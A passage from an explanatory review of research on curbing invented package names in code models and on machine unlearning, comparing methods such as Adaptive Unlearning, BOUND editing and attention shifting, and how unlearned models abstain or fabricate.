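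| Model and method | Invented, as a share of all names | Coding average | Drift on code | Drift on instructions | Drift on package questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 21.2% | 67.0% | – | – | – |
| 7B, gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 7B, Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6% | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.42 |
| 16B, original | 27.8% | 77.4% | – | – | – |
| 16B, gradient ascent | 13.8% | 77.4% | 0.03 | 0.32 | 1.60 |
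| 16B, Adaptive Unlearning | 6.1% | 73.2% | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

Adaptive Unlearning left the fewest invented names in both models. The smaller model's scores on the coding tests did not drop, but the larger model's fell by 4.2 points. Gradient ascent halved the larger model's rate of invented names while barely lowering its coding scores, so someone who mainly wants working code might prefer it.

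Spracklen and colleagues argue that the method affects only package questions, but their evidence supports this only for ordinary coding, not for general instructions. The 7B model drifted 18 times as much on package questions as on code. Its drift on general instructions was 0.99, about 12 times its drift on code and 70% of its drift on package questions. Drift measures how much the model changed, not whether it became worse at following instructions, which they didn't test.

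The test was also narrow. Training began with 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented names, and the 40 test prompts were two variants of each. The results therefore show that the improvement holds when prompts are reworded, but not that it extends to new programming tasks. The rates come mainly from package lists the model gave when asked, rather than from the code.

In the 7B model, suppressing invented names worked much better when training also reinforced real ones. Suppression alone left 12.4% of names invented and reinforcement alone left 12.1%, while doing both left 2.6%. On a prompt about web frameworks, the invented names "wsgi" and "asgi" became less likely during training, while the probability of the real names "uvicorn" and "wsgiref" rose from almost zero to near certainty. In the 16B model, suppression alone was nearly as effective as the full method, leaving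 7.1% of names invented, but the coding average fell to 62.0%.

### Finding and editing a boundary

BOUND, from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, changes only a few parts of the model. For each prompt, it compares the model's scores for invented and real names at the start of the answer:

risk = combined score of invented names − λ × combined score of real names

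It then calculates how sensitive this risk is to each weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers, averages the results over many prompts, and selects the five most influential matrices. Training adds a small adjustment to each and leaves the original weights unchanged. The adjustments take up about 731 kilobytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a fully retrained copy of the model.

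The training loss has three parts:

1.0 × loss on real names + 0.15 × loss on invented names + 0.03 × drift from the original model

The first part is the ordinary prediction loss on a list of the real packages the model had already suggested. The second is the average of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of an invented name. Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, this term approaches a minimum of zero as p approaches zero, so lowering the probability of an already unlikely name reduces it very little. The third compares the edited and original models' next-token probabilities on the original prompts and on other prompts about real packages.

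Liu and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts that had produced invented package names in at least three of five attempts. They edited each model with 50 prompts, repeated this with three other sets of 50, and averaged the results. The invented share of all package names fell from 44.6% to 9.0% on the prompts used for editing, and from 44.2% to 15.3% on hundreds of other prompts. The second result is better evidence of generalisation than a test on reworded versions of the editing prompts, though 31% of answers to the new prompts still contained at least one invented name.

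The improvement carried over only weakly to code. When the edited models wrote programs instead of recommending packages, the share of invented packages fell from 26.2% to 22.8%, a relative reduction of 12.8%. A developer who tested only package recommendations would greatly overestimate how much the edits improve a program's imports. On a general coding test, the edits changed the share of problems solved at the first attempt by less than 1.5 percentage points.

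Some competing methods appeared to do better because the edited models stopped naming packages. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the prompts used for editing. ROME and MEMIT are the fact-editing methods, adapted here to package lists, and DINM is designed to reduce toxic language.

| Method | Answers with an invented name | Invented, as a share of all names | Answers with a real name |
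|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 43.1% | 81.5% |
| BOUND | 31.8% | 14.2% | 86.9% |
| ROME | 15.9% | 43.0% | 1.1% |
| DINM | 3.2% | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| MEMIT | 73.4% | 39.0% | 83.1% |

After editing with ROME, the model gave far fewer answers with invented names, but it also gave hardly any with real ones. The share of names that were invented did not change. When Liu and colleagues removed the first part of BOUND's loss, the share of answers with a real name similarly fell from 82% to 15%, averaged over the three models. When they instead removed the penalty on invented names, the invented share of all names rose from 15% to 56%.

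### Why packages are a favourable case

Unlearning is better suited to invented package names than to wrong birthdays, partly because an invented name is wrong in answer to any question, so training can penalise it everywhere. "3 July" is the wrong birthday for most people but the right one for some, so penalising it would suppress correct answers as well as wrong ones. A registry of valid dates wouldn't help, because it would include every day of the year.

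Models have also usually learned some of the right answers. Programs and tutorials mention popular packages often, so these names, like the titles of well-known books, are not among the facts seen only once, for which the theorems predict errors. Spracklen and colleagues chose training prompts that led the original model to name at least one real package as well as an invented one, so training could shift probability from the invented name to the real one. For a stranger's birthday, the model has usually learned no right answer that training could reinforce.

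Even so, both studies test only whether a package exists. A model that recommended the same popular mathematics package for every task would be useless, even though it would invent no names and give a real one in every answer. Attackers can also exploit the test by registering an invented name. Once the name is in the registry, Adaptive Unlearning treats it as real and reinforces it.

Anyone with a registry can also use it to filter every unlisted name out of a model's answers. Spracklen and colleagues reply that a filter needs access to the registry each time and slows the model down, and that the model may produce another unlisted name when it regenerates the answer. Unlearning still helps where nobody has installed a filter. They accept that their method needs a source of truth that can be checked automatically, such as a registry, a bibliography or a proof checker, and that it doesn't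 suit open-ended factual claims.

Neither study measured confidence calibration or abstention. Drift compares a model with its earlier version, so it doesn't measure calibration. In the BOUND tests, "I don't know of a package for this" would count the same as an empty or broken answer, because none of them names a package. Researchers could test abstention by mixing in tasks for which no suitable package exists, then checking whether the edited model declines those tasks and still answers the others.

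### When forgetting the truth produces falsehoods

Unlearning can also turn a right answer into a false one. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) used several methods to remove the fact that Evelyn Desmet, an invented author, was born in Brussels, and then asked where Desmet was born. After ULD, which subtracts the scores of a small model trained on the unwanted facts, the model answered "London, England". After NPO with extra training on retained facts, it answered "everybody".

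Tan and colleagues propose attention shifting, which reduces the model's attention to the words that carry a fact. The method masks each word in turn to measure how much that word affects the model's certainty. It then multiplies the attention on the important words by 1 − λ and rescales all the shares to sum to 1. For example, if three words receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the attention, and λ is 0.8 for the first word and 0 for the others, the shares become 17%, 50% and 33%. Small added modules are trained to reproduce these shares. For facts that the model should keep, they are trained to increase attention to the important words.

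With this method, the model replied "Nobody knows." In the main test, GPT-4 judged the answers and found no fabrications and no leaks of the removed facts. Accuracy on other invented authors rose by 6 points, and accuracy on real-world facts fell by 3. With reworded or noisy questions, the hallucination rate was 5 to 7%.

The 0% result doesn't mean that the model learned to say "I don't know". One of its other answers broke off into garbled text after "Jaime was born on", which is neither a plausible falsehood nor a useful abstention. "Nobody knows" also differs from "I don't know", because it is false if anyone knows where Desmet was born.

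*BLADE* (2026) defends an unlearning method that sometimes produces meaningless strings of tokens. It argues that obvious nonsense is safer than a believable wrong answer about sensitive matters, and that a separate step could replace the nonsense with "I don't know". The argument is reasonable if that step can reliably recognise the nonsense.

A model trained to abstain after unlearning may not do so consistently. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested several unlearning methods using questions about hazardous biology. One method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on the unwanted material in a random direction. It removed much of the knowledge, but the model declined only 1.4% of the questions, compared with 1.9% before unlearning. Further training on "I don't know" replies raised the rate to 63.4%, but when asked the same questions again, the model declined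 only 26.2% of the total both times.

Multiple-choice tests can overstate how well unlearned models abstain. After gradient ascent or NPO, models often chose option E when it was "I don't know," but they chose it about as often when it was "I like the weather in California." When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected by chance. The models assigned extremely high probability to their first token, so their "I don't know" answers did not express uncertainty.

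Gu and colleagues had more success with ReVa, which pushes the model's activations towards the pattern they show when it declines a question. Applied after RMU, ReVa led the model to decline 60.9% of the questions once and 45.4% twice. But in a multiple-choice test with an "I don't know" option, the model chose that option only 7.2% of the time.

### Should an unlearned model match a retrained one?

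These studies count fabrication as a failure, but under another definition of unlearning it would sometimes be a success. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "machine unlearning" should mean removing the influence of specified training data, so that the model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. They treat suppression, editing and refusal as different goals that need different tests. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), Yang and Yeung likewise describe good unlearning as a return to the retrained model's probabilities, "not answer suppression".

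A model never trained on Desmet's birthplace might well guess London. If so, ULD's false answer meets the retraining standard. In Tan and colleagues' tests, ULD scored highest for resemblance to a retrained model, at 0.89, while attention shifting scored only 0.17. Tan and colleagues argue that the standard may be wrong where hallucination matters, because a refusal is better than a guess.

Part of this dispute is about which model to retrain. A base model retrained without the fact would often guess, but one that also received good abstention training would say "I don't know". Matching the second model would satisfy both sides.

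The work on packages suppresses invented names and reinforces real ones. This is not unlearning under Yoon and colleagues' definition, because the invented names were mostly not in the training data, so there is nothing to leave out and no retrained model to match. The right test is whether the new answers are better.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, set a third standard, under which a fact is gone only if nobody can infer it from what the model still states. A model may no longer say that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still say that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They scored unlearning by how much it reduced a judge's ability to establish the fact. In one test of NPO on Llama 3 8B, the score fell from 0.69 when the judge saw only the model's direct answer to 0.59 when it also saw related facts. Facts the model held with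 low confidence also helped the judge. False beliefs may support one another in the same way, so suppressing one may not be enough.

### Less likely than if the model had never learned it

Unlearning can also go too far. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, which of 12 cities each of 108 invented people was born in. He then made the models unlearn 48 of these people and compared them with models that had never learned about those 48.

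NPO and RMU made the right city less likely than it was in models never taught it, though not knowing someone's birthplace is no reason to rule out the true city in particular. In GPT-2, the city's average log-probability was −9.0 in the never-taught model, but −33 and −36 in two models after NPO. In Qwen3, NPO pushed it 23 to 46 nats below the never-taught level, and RMU pushed it 8 nats below. Yang and Yeung found a smaller gap, about 2.8 nats, in other models.

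Part of the drop came from general damage to the models. Kaleem also asked about 48 people whom none of the models had learned about, and the GPT-2 models' scores for those people's cities fell too. This general damage accounts for nearly two thirds of the drop after NPO. The remaining 8 to 10 nats were specific to the people the models had unlearned. In Qwen3, this specific part was larger, at 13 to 32 nats.

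The never-taught model was not an ideal standard either. Spreading probability evenly over 12 cities would give each a log-probability of about −2.5, far above the model's −9.0. The model was probably overconfident about wrong cities, as other models have been about people absent from their training data, so restoring its probabilities exactly would restore that overconfidence too.

A very low probability also doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. Kaleem built some models in which unlearning could change only the upper layers, so the facts remained in the lower ones. Their answers were almost indistinguishable from the never-taught model's. After NPO on the whole network, simple classifiers found little trace of the cities in the models' activations. But when Kaleem retrained the models on half of the unlearned people, they recovered facts about the other half better than the never-taught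 model did. His models were small and each fact was a single token, so the size of these effects could differ in larger systems.

Over-suppressing a false output can cause problems if the output later becomes true. For example, a developer could publish a useful package under a name that a model had invented. If unlearning had pushed that name far below its ordinary probability, the model might still fail to suggest the package after training on new data that includes it. A filter that checks names against the package registry would need only an updated copy.
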